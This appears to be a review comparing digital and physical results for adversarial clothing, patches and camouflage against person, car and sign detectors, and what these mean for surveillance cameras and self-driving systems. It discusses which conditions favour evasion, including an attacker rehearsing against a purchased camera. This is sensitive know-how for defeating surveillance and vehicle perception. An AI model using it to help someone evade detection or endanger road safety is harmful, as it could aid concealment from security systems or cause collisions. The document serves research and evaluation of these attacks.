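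Printing and the camera do not account for all of the gap between the digital and physical scores. The team had computed the texture for a different car, so software had to stretch and cut it to fit the Peugeot and enlarge it from a design made for a 1:24 scale model. The windows, wheels and headlights stayed uncovered. The photographs were also easier for the detectors than the simulated scenes, as the low miss rates for the plain car show. Di and colleagues name the adaptation of the texture, environmental interference and the robustness of the detectors as possible causes but did not measure their effects separately.

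*AdvReal* reports physical rates both far above and far below its digital ones. The physical trial tested YOLOv5 on photographs of people wearing printed shirts and trousers, taken at three distances in good and poor light.

| Pattern | Digital | 2 m, good light | 3 m, good light | 4 m, good light | 2 m, poor light | 3 m, poor light | 4 m, poor light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (2019) | 51.52% | 81.08% | 35.14% | 27.03% | 35.14% | 12.50% | 11.11% |
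| T-shirt patch of 2020 | 43.72% | 81.08% | 72.97% | 8.11% | 100.00% | 27.78% | 13.89% |
| NatPatch | 16.23% | 64.86% | 13.51% | 0.00% | 2.70% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Texture of 2022 | 69.05% | 97.37% | 81.58% | 21.05% | 96.67% | 83.33% | 23.33% |
| T-SEA | 50.65% | 83.78% | 93.75% | 81.08% | 90.00% | 94.87% | 97.78% |
| Team's own, computed on YOLOv2 | 74.46% | 81.08% | 92.86% | 97.30% | 94.12% | 94.44% | 34.21% |
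| Team's own, computed on YOLOv5 | 92.21% | 83.78% | 94.59% | 97.30% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 90.91% |

For the first six patterns, 12 of the 18 physical rates in good light are higher than the corresponding digital rate. The 2022 texture has a digital rate of 69%, close to its physical average of 67% in good light. But that average includes rates of 97% at 2 metres and 21% at 4 metres, so the digital rate is a poor prediction at both distances.

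The samples are small. The team took 111 photographs of each pattern, apparently in each kind of light, which is about 37 at each distance. Many of the percentages match a set of 37 (81.08% is 30 out of 37), though some must come from slightly larger or smaller sets. With 37 photographs, a rate near 50% has a random error of about ±16 points.

Several differences between the two tests stand in the way of a clean comparison:

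- **Distance.** The digital rate averages over figures at every distance from 1 to 4 metres.
- **Angle.** The rendered figures faced in random directions. The physical tables do not give the angles, and in separate videos of people turning, the patterns worked better from the front and back than from the side. If most of the photographs showed people from the front, that alone would raise the physical rates.
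- **Coverage.** The real garments carried the same area of pattern as the rendered ones, but how much of it the camera captures still depends on the pose, the fit and the angle.

The physical tables also have no control garment, which matters most at 2 metres in good light. Three very different patterns all have a success rate of 81.08% in those conditions, and even NatPatch succeeded in 24 of 37 photographs. In poor light at the same distance, NatPatch succeeded in only one. Since the detector could find people at 2 metres even in poor light, the high rates in good light may partly reflect something else about those photographs, such as exposure or framing. A few photographs of someone in plain clothes would have shown whether this was the case.

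The paper gives physical rates by distance only for YOLOv5. For YOLOv12, it shows only example pictures from the physical trial, so readers have no physical rate to compare with the 70.13% digital rate, which the abstract describes as physical.

### Whether the ranking carries over

A ranking is easier to predict than a percentage, because the order can stay the same even if every pattern loses part of its effect in physical trials. In the visible-thermal study, for example, the adversarial clothing beat the earlier patch, and the earlier patch beat the random pattern, on all five detectors, both digitally and physically. The gaps were large, especially between the adversarial clothing and everything else.

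The patterns in *AdvReal* have closer scores, and their order changes between the digital and physical tests. The first six patterns in the table form 15 pairs. At 4 metres in good light, 12 pairs have the same order as in the digital test, compared with 11 at 3 metres and nine at 2 metres, where another three are tied. Random guessing would order about half the pairs correctly. NatPatch is the weakest pattern in the digital test and in every physical test in good light.

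Digital scores did not predict T-SEA's strong physical performance. AdvPatch and T-SEA are less than one point apart digitally, but at 4 metres in good light, AdvPatch succeeded in about 10 of 37 photographs and T-SEA in about 30. The 2022 texture led T-SEA by 18 points digitally but was far behind T-SEA at 4 metres.

A different digital test would have made different mistakes. Wang and colleagues also ranked these designs on YOLOv5 with rendered people:

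| Pattern | Digital rate in *AdvTiles* | Digital rate in the earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (2019) | 12.6% | 51.52% |
| NatPatch | 37.7% | 16.23% |
| Texture of 2022 | 39.1% | 69.05% |
| T-SEA | 41.2% | 50.65% |
| AdvCaT (2023) | 73.6% | 0.00% |

In digital tests, Wang and colleagues ranked T-SEA above the 2022 texture and AdvPatch, which matches the physical averages in *AdvReal*. But they also ranked NatPatch above AdvPatch, whereas in *AdvReal*'s physical trials AdvPatch did better than NatPatch at every distance and in both kinds of light. The two teams may have used versions of the patterns computed on different detectors, and they rendered the human figures differently. These choices can change a digital score as much as moving from simulation to physical trials does.

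AdvCaT would have been the most useful pattern to test physically, because it was the strongest of the five in one digital test and had no effect in the other. *AdvReal* left it out of the physical tables. Wang and colleagues did film people wearing it, and report that its success varied widely with viewing angle, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. In their digital test, its success rate also varied with angle, from 19.6% to 77.0%.

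Bagley and colleagues found that their superpixel patches kept most of their lead over AdvPatch on the cardboard rig. With real people, they could not compare the scores frame by frame because the poses in the two recordings matched only roughly. Both patches had some success but failed in most of the difficult positions.

Digital scores predict the physical ranking of defences even less reliably. Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences digitally and physically against their combined outfit, which they computed on three versions of Faster R-CNN. A good defence has a high average precision (AP) in the digital test and a low attack success rate in the physical one.

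| Defence | Digital AP | Digital rank | Physical success rate | Physical rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 17.24% | 1 | 87.50% | 5 |
| Adversarial training | 11.08% | 2 | 64.84% | 1 |
| FNC | 3.71% | 3 | 98.44% | 9 |
| UDF | 1.65% | 4 | 81.25% | 3 |
| LGS | 1.19% | 5 | 82.81% | 4 |
| IDBD | 0.76% | 6 | 69.53% | 2 |
| SAC | 0.60% | 7 (tied) | 96.09% | 7 (tied) |
| NAPGuard | 0.60% | 7 (tied) | 96.09% | 7 (tied) |
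| APE | 0.36% | 9 | 94.53% | 6 |

Jedi drops from first place in the digital tests to fifth in the physical ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its good digital result depended on the rendering, which was less realistic than a photograph. This is plausible because Jedi looks for regions with dense detail, and printing and photography blur fine detail. Jedi also protects better at close range, which fits this explanation. With the outfit computed against adversarial training, Jedi drops from the best defence digitally to the worst physically, and the detector missed the wearer more often with Jedi (83.59%) than with no defence (67.97%).

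The change of metric may also have contributed, because AP can rise when a defence restores low-confidence boxes that don't count towards the physical rate. Seven of the nine digital scores are below 4%, so much of the digital ranking depends on differences of one or two percentage points between defences that had all nearly failed.

The digital test predicted the physical result less accurately for the outfit computed on the undefended detector. In the digital test, AP was only 0.87% with LGS and 1.72% with IDBD, so both defences looked useless. In the physical trial, the detector found the wearer in 72% of the images with LGS and 75% with IDBD. A team that used the digital results to choose which defences to try on real clothes would have discarded two that worked well against this outfit.

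Rankings of detectors can also change between simulation and physical trials. In the car study, the camouflage raised RT-DETR's miss rate more than that of YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 in simulation, but less on the real car. In Wu and colleagues' digital test, a patch computed on YOLOv2 lowered the AP of a version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2% to 21.5%, yet the same detector was the most robust against printed posters, with only slight losses. Bagley and colleagues' patches transferred digitally, but their physical black-box results were too weak to report. A digital transfer score is therefore weak evidence that a patch will transfer when printed, though some do. T-SEA was highly effective against YOLOv5 in the *AdvReal* trial without having been computed on that detector.

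### Whether the direction of an effect carries over

Digital tests are best at showing whether a change to a pattern or a detector helps or hurts when the effect is large. In Xu and colleagues' study, simulating creased cloth raised the success rate by 26 percentage points digitally and 20 physically on YOLOv2, and by 27 and 21 on Faster R-CNN. By contrast, simulated warping weakened Wu and colleagues' patterns in both digital and physical tests.

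Zhang and colleagues' main finding about adversarial training also held in physical trials. In simulation, the defended detector's AP was 62.65% against the outfit computed on the undefended detector and 5.97% against the outfit designed against the defended detector. The corresponding physical attack success rates were 5.47% and 76.56%.

It is less clear how well digital scores predict the physical benefit of computing a pattern on the detector under test. In *AdvReal*'s digital test, the pattern computed on that detector, YOLOv5, beat the one computed on YOLOv2 by 18 points. In the physical trial, its average lead over three distances was less than 2 points in good light and 23 points in poor light. The lead in good light had little room to be larger, because both patterns succeeded in at least 90% of the photographs. Most of the lead in poor light came from the photographs at 4 metres.

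Some effects measured digitally disappear in physical trials. In the visible-thermal study, the detector that combines the two images at an early stage missed 0.2% of rendered people in ordinary clothes and 15.6% of those with a random pattern. In the physical trial, it missed 15.2% of people in ordinary clothes and 15.6% of those with a random pattern. The digital results suggested that almost any unusual pattern would hide some people from this detector, but the physical results did not support that.

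Predicting physical results from digital scores is also risky when an effect depends on fine detail. In Xu and colleagues' supplement, sharpening a pattern raised its digital score but apparently lowered its physical one. Software can reproduce an edge exactly every time, so detail that a camera may lose still tends to raise the digital score.

Digital and physical tests have also shown opposite trends with distance. In Wang and colleagues' digital test, AdvPatch's success rate rose from 1.4% at 3 metres to 28.1% at 9 metres. In *AdvReal*'s physical trial, it fell from 81% at 2 metres to 27% at 4 metres. The two ranges barely overlap, however, and the digital rise came from the detector missing more people at longer distances, not from a stronger attack. The rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2% over the same distances and was higher than AdvPatch's at both ends.

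The effect of poor light in the physical trial varied by attack. It lowered AdvPatch's average rate from 48% to 20% and NatPatch's from 26% to 1%, but raised T-SEA's from 86% to 94%. *AdvReal* describes its own method as stable under poor light. That holds for the version computed on YOLOv5, but the rate for the version computed on YOLOv2 fell from 97% to 34% in poor light at 4 metres. A single digital rate computed over a mixture of well-lit and dark scenes cannot show these differences.

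When the effect is small, the physical test may also get the direction wrong. On the real car, the camouflage seemed to help two detectors. Faster R-CNN's miss rate fell from 13.6% to 10.4%, and the miss rate of SSD, an older one-stage detector, fell from 14.1% to 12.7%. If about half of the 394 photographs showed the camouflaged car, differences of this size are well within random error. The team also took the two sets of photographs about a week apart, so the weather and light had changed.

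Whether an attack appears stronger or weaker in a physical trial than in simulation can also depend on the score. On the scale model, camouflage reduced YOLOv5's precision from 97.40% to 45.13%, so more than half of its boxes were wrong. This was a larger drop than in simulation, where precision fell from 78.39% to 52.12%. But YOLOv5 also missed the camouflaged car less often than the plain one, so by that measure the camouflage backfired.

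Di and colleagues took another 200 photographs of the camouflaged car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of them, compared with 17.0% by day, and the team concluded that dim light weakens the camouflage. But they had no evening photographs of the plain car for comparison. Faster R-CNN missed the camouflaged car in 0.5% of the evening photographs, far less often than it had missed the plain car by day, so the car was probably easier to detect in the evening photographs for reasons unrelated to the camouflage.

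## From a trial to a camera system in use

Most physical trials count the frames in which a detector misses the wearer. A camera system in use combines many frames, often from several cameras, to raise an alarm, record someone's path or trigger braking. In their review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that single-frame scores cannot establish how robust such a system is, because it may detect the person in a later frame or through a thermal camera.

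### From missed frames to a missed person

Suppose a pattern has an attack success rate of 90% and its wearer is in view for 100 frames, or four seconds at 25 frames per second. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance that the detector misses the wearer in all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If the detector instead misses the wearer in either every frame or none, the chance is 90%, even though the success rate is the same.

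Real footage lies in between. If the 100 frames form ten independent blocks of ten, and all the frames in a block give the same result, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

The alarm rule matters as much as the dependence between frames. To avoid false alarms, an operator may require detections in several consecutive frames. The table gives the chance that the wearer passes without an alarm.

| Alarm rule | Independent frames | Ten blocks of ten | All frames fail together |
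|---|---|---|---|
| One detected frame | 0.003% | 35% | 90% |
| Two in a row | 40% | 35% | 90% |
| Four in a row | 99% | 35% | 90% |

Requiring four detections in a row before raising an alarm protects the wearer almost completely when detections are scattered, because they rarely form such a run, but it makes no difference when detections come in long stretches. Clothing with a 90% success rate could therefore give the wearer almost any chance of passing unnoticed, and most clothing trials don't report how the misses cluster or what would trigger an alarm.

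### SeqASR, CVaR and NDR

In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues scored whole videos with three measures:

- SeqASR, the sequence-level attack success rate, is the share of frames in which the detector's confidence is below 0.3 or its IoU is below 0.1. The software calculates it for each video and then averages over videos.
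- CVaR (conditional value at risk, a measure from finance) is the average confidence in the tenth of each video's frames where confidence is highest, again averaged over videos. A low value means a strong attack.
- NDR, the non-detection rate, is the share of videos in which even the highest confidence and the highest IoU stay below their thresholds.

With *c* for confidence, *V* for the number of videos and *T* for the frames in each, two of the definitions are:

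$$\text{SeqASR}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\left[c_{v,t}<0.3\ \text{or}\ \text{IoU}_{v,t}<0.1\right]$$

$$\text{NDR}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_t c_{v,t}<0.3\ \text{and}\ \max_t \text{IoU}_{v,t}<0.1\right]$$

Despite its name, SeqASR is an average over frames, so it does not measure unbroken concealment. If the detector found the wearer in exactly one frame of every 100-frame video, SeqASR would be 99% and NDR would be zero.

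CVaR measures how exposed the wearer was at the worst moments. For example, a detector might find the wearer in ten frames of each of two 100-frame videos, with a confidence of 0.95 in the first video and 0.35 in the second. SeqASR would be 90% for both, but CVaR would be 95 for the first and 35 for the second, on a scale of 0 to 100. If an operator raised the confidence threshold to 0.4, the detector would still find the wearer in the first video but would miss them in every frame of the second.

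The formulas also differ in that a confident box in the wrong place counts as an attack success under SeqASR but makes the whole video count as a failure under NDR. If the software followed the printed formula, NDR may slightly understate how often the wearer had no matching box throughout a video.

The table shows the results on YOLOv3, the detector used to compute the patterns. The bottom three rows are for versions of the outfit made without one part of the method.

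| Clothing | SeqASR, digital | SeqASR, physical | CVaR, digital | CVaR, physical | NDR, digital | NDR, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 94.7% | 86.2% | 22.0 | 51.6 | 73.6% | 39.6% |
| No patterned hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 60.5 | 73.5 | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| Computed from single frames | 86.1% | 71.3% | 41.8 | 77.0 | 43.1% | 4.2% |
| No cloth simulation | 58.3% | 56.6% | 73.9 | 84.5 | 13.9% | 2.1% |

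The full design's SeqASR fell by less than 9 points from the digital to the physical test, but its NDR fell by 34 points. Its physical CVaR of 51.6 is well above the detection threshold of 30, so the detector typically detected the wearer with fairly high confidence at the most exposed moments.

The main text mentions 200 filmed clips, but the supplement describes 48 for each version of the clothing, and the four physical NDR values match 19, 6, 2 and 1 out of 48. Even if the clips were independent, 19 out of 48 would give a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 54%.

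Each three-second clip has about 180 frames, but the misses cluster so strongly that the reported 39.6% is close to what six independent moments would give (0.862⁶ ≈ 41%). This comparison is rough because success rates also differ between clips.

Someone who crosses a car park in 30 seconds has to go undetected through ten three-second stretches. The chance of this would be about 0.01% if the stretches were independent, but could be as high as 39.6% if they all had the same result.

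### Trackers, several cameras and human viewers

Many systems pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, which links them into a path for each person. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual rule, in which the tracker starts a path after a set number of consecutive detections and deletes it after a set number of consecutive misses. Apollo, an open driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, uses four detections and six misses, while a tracker from a research paper uses four detections and 40 misses.

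A pattern that takes effect after a path has started must therefore make the detector miss the wearer in many frames in a row. If the pattern works in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses the wearer in all of the next six frames is 53%, but for the next 40 frames it is only 1.5%.

An attack can also disturb a tracker without hiding anyone for long. If the wearer's path breaks and the tracker starts a new one, the system may treat the wearer as a different person. Dela Cruz and colleagues count such identity switches among the failures that matter in surveillance. A switch would make it harder for an operator to follow one person across a site, but it would not affect an alarm that has already gone off.

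Additional cameras help if they fail at different moments. Suppose each of three cameras has a 40% chance of missing the wearer for the whole visit. The chance that all three miss the wearer is 6.4% if the cameras fail independently, and 40% if they always fail together. Joint failure is less likely when the cameras have different viewing angles and more likely when they all use the same detector.

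A person wearing the pattern still appears in the recording, and a guard watching the live picture sees them in an unusual outfit. They may go unseen if the guard looks only at clips the software has flagged. Conspicuous clothes can also make the wearer easier to find in a later search. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, cites reports that US police have searched Flock's camera network for people by description, with phrases such as "person wearing orange vest and construction hat".

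### Unknown and updated detectors

To fool a camera whose detector is unknown, a pattern has to transfer, meaning it must work on detectors it was not computed on. The sequence-level clothing transferred fairly well. Zhou and colleagues computed its pattern only on YOLOv3, but its physical SeqASR was 84.1% on YOLOv8, 69.6% on SSD and 62.8% on Deformable DETR. They report no NDR for these detectors. On YOLOv3, the versions with a physical SeqASR between 57% and 71% kept the wearer hidden throughout in at most 12.5% of clips, so unbroken concealment from Deformable DETR was probably rare. Other patterns, including those on the cardboard rig, transferred worse.

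Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *DAP*, aimed at edge-based smart cameras, which run a small detector on the device itself. Their patch looks like a natural image, and they computed it to survive creases in cloth. For the physical test, they photographed one person holding a printed patch, in 100 samples with different angles, sizes and perspectives. On YOLOv3tiny, a reduced version of YOLOv3, the patch succeeded in 75% of the samples when the paper was smooth and in 65% when it was crumpled. An older natural-looking patch reached 30% and 20%. (One sentence in the supplement gives the detector's recall with creases as 45%, which would make the success rate 55% instead of 65%.)

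The paper's best-known figures are this 65% and a digital success rate of 82.28%, but they are for different detectors. The digital rate is for YOLOv7, on which the physical rate was 52%, about 30 points lower. Subtracting the 65% instead would understate the loss from printing and photography as 17 points. The test also counted photographs, not alarms, so it shows how a detector of the kind found in smart cameras responds, but not how a complete camera does.

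An operator can also replace the detector or train it on known patterns. Bill Swearingen, who designs anti-surveillance clothing under the name noRecognition, keeps the strongest patterns off the internet to prevent this, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). A wearer cannot tell when an update stops the clothes from working.

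### Why a site's own statistics would not reveal the attack

An operator may not notice such clothing from the system's overall results if few people wear it. Suppose 10,000 people pass a site and the detector finds 9,500 of them, with 500 false boxes. If ten of the people it found had instead worn a pattern that worked perfectly, it would have found 9,490. Recall would fall from 95% to 94.9%, and precision would stay at about 95%.

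| Measure | Without the pattern | Ten wearers hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.00% | 94.90% |
| Precision | 95.00% | 94.99% |
| F1 | 95.00% | 94.95% |

The wearers make up only 0.1% of the people, so they cannot lower recall by more than 0.1 percentage points. A routine check would not detect a drop this small. If staff compared the detector's output with a hand count of 1,000 people, the random error in recall would be about ±1.4 percentage points, and the sample would have a 37% chance of containing no wearers. The system's log would not show the drop either, because it has no entries for people the detector misses.

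A camera system can therefore have good overall figures and still miss all of the few people who are trying to hide. To measure how often it misses them, the operator has to send people in adversarial clothing past the cameras and score them separately.

### Driving systems in simulation

Researchers have tested complete systems more thoroughly for cars than for surveillance cameras. Wang and colleagues examined five combinations of a detector and a printed pattern meant to hide a stop sign. They filmed the altered signs from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often each detector found them at each distance, and used those rates to simulate a car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The patterns' average success rates against the detectors alone ranged from 5% to 71%, but the simulated car stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

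The average success rates were misleading because they gave every distance equal weight. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. One pattern's overall success rate was 53%, but YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had already established the sign's path before the car needed to brake.

The highest rate, 71.2% on YOLOv2, is also weaker than it looks because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest YOLOv2 could not detect the unaltered sign either. The unaltered sign's average miss rate over the same nine ranges was 66.4%, so the pattern added less than 5 percentage points.

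Braking strength also changed the outcome. In a separate test at 35 mph, a pattern computed on YOLOv5 made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with gentle braking and Apollo's tracking rule, and in none with hard braking. At that speed, the car needs about 36 metres to stop with gentle braking and about 20 with hard braking. The pattern hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 30 metres but in only 12% of frames between 20 and 25, so a car that braked hard could still stop after it detected the sign.

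The team ran the same kind of simulation with the 2020 adversarial T-shirt, using software to add it to filmed pedestrians. The table shows how often the car hit the pedestrian in ten runs of each combination.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 35 mph | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The average collision rate is 47%, so clothing can cause a failure of the whole system, at least in simulation. But the average hides the effect of speed. A faster car has to detect the pedestrian from farther away, where the pattern worked better. In the sign test, the team left out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph, apparently because the car did not always stop for an unaltered sign. Some of the 100% collision rates for pedestrians may also be partly due to the car not always stopping for people in plain clothes, but the results table has no collision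 rate for plain clothes.

When the team recomputed the pattern for the distances at which the car must decide whether to brake, the average collision rate rose to 82%. So an attack that fails against a complete system may have been designed for the wrong distances.

How long an error lasts matters for false detections too. In *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), simulated pedestrians wore a flower pattern meant to make a car detect a stop sign that was not there. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two who stood still with half of the pattern each. Two who walked alongside the car, and so stayed in view, stopped it in up to 50% of runs. Although the pattern was not meant to hide anyone, the result supports the point that a car's software filters out brief errors.

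### Traffic signs and commercial cars

The same research group later drove four popular car models past altered stop and speed-limit signs at 5 mph (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They reproduced three published attacks, using two detectors to generate each one, and tested them on every sign-recognition function the cars had. This gave 30 combinations, and they ran each three times.

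Of these, 28 never worked. The other two worked in all three runs, both against one car's stop-sign function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between detectors. The published rates did not predict which attacks would work. One of the two successful attacks had an original transfer rate of 18.9%, and the attack with a rate of 89.8% failed on every car.

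Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success. An attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight. The test also took place in bright sunshine on an empty rooftop. Still, 28 failures out of 30 would be very unlikely if the true average were near 51.6%.

One likely reason is that the cars keep detected signs in memory. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To defeat such a car, a pattern has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If an attack has an independent 80% chance of hiding the sign on each of five stretches of road, its average success rate is 80%, but its chance of hiding the sign on all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. When the team rescored older attacks by a rule of this kind, some rates of about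 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

The result does not carry over directly to pedestrians, because a car can store a sign's location but not where a walking person will be a minute later. It applies more closely to an intruder alarm, because one qualifying detection triggers the alarm and later misses cannot cancel it.

### Clothing on products in use

Researchers do not appear to have published a controlled trial of adversarial clothing on a commercial person-detection system. The nearest thing is a consumer review, Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. A journalist set up an Imou home security camera to send a phone alert whenever it detected a human, then walked past it in ordinary clothes and in each product. Four products from Yelo Pomelo and every garment from AntiAI Clothing prevented the alert. The garments did not fool a separate model that estimates body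 poses.

This tested a whole product, with its own detector and alarm rule, and the result is notable because the makers presumably had no access to that detector. But the review doesn't give the number of walks, the distances or the lighting conditions, and it includes no result for an ordinary garment with a loud print. Some home cameras also limit how often they send alerts, so a second walk soon after the first might not trigger one, whatever the person wore. Repeating the plain-clothes walk between garments would have ruled this out.

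Other recent demonstrations provide less evidence. In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, a reporter held a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert in front of a camera connected to a screen, and the box marked "PERSON" disappeared. Weckert made the shirt in response to new police cameras in Berlin, but the demonstration used a different camera. In August 2026, TechSpot reported that Swearingen had covered a Toyota with a noRecognition pattern and driven it past a Flock camera. Swearingen said the test proved that the pattern works, but the report contains no counts, and a car is much larger and more rigid than a shirt. The project's roughly 31 million other tests were digital and used 11 open-source models.

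Companies that sell surveillance software have published demonstrations meant to show that adversarial clothing does not work. Biometric Update reported in 2023 that NtechLab had found every face in a promotional video from the clothing brand Cap_able. The test involved face detection, which is a different task from detecting a whole person, and NtechLab had a commercial interest in publicising the result.

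### Whether trials overstate or understate the threat

Published trials probably overstate what a wearer can expect. The tested pattern is usually the best of several, the detector is often the one used to compute the pattern, and the score is an average over frames. The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% on commercial cars shows how large the difference can be.

Overstating how well adversarial clothing works can harm people who rely on it. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of physical testing, reports that advocates had approached several of its authors about using adversarial techniques in high-risk situations. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) similarly warns that buyers of clothing meant to defeat face recognition have no reason to trust untested products.

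However, a trial that averages over every angle and distance can understate what a prepared attacker could do. Suppose a garment always works on 40% of the routes past a camera and never on the others. A trial would report a 40% success rate, but an attacker who knew which routes worked would succeed every time. With some garments, the attacker can also choose when to activate the pattern. The heated garment by Long and colleagues looks like a plain black T-shirt until its wearer switches the pattern on.

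Rehearsal helps an attacker only if the results are repeatable. The trials with real clothes suggest that they are, since the detector's misses seem to depend on angle, distance and light. If the misses were scattered at random over the frames, no choice of route would improve the odds, and a single detection would soon give the wearer away. An attacker can buy the same home camera and practise in front of it. A police or airport system is harder to rehearse against, because its detector and alarm rule are usually secret and every failed attempt may set off the alarm.
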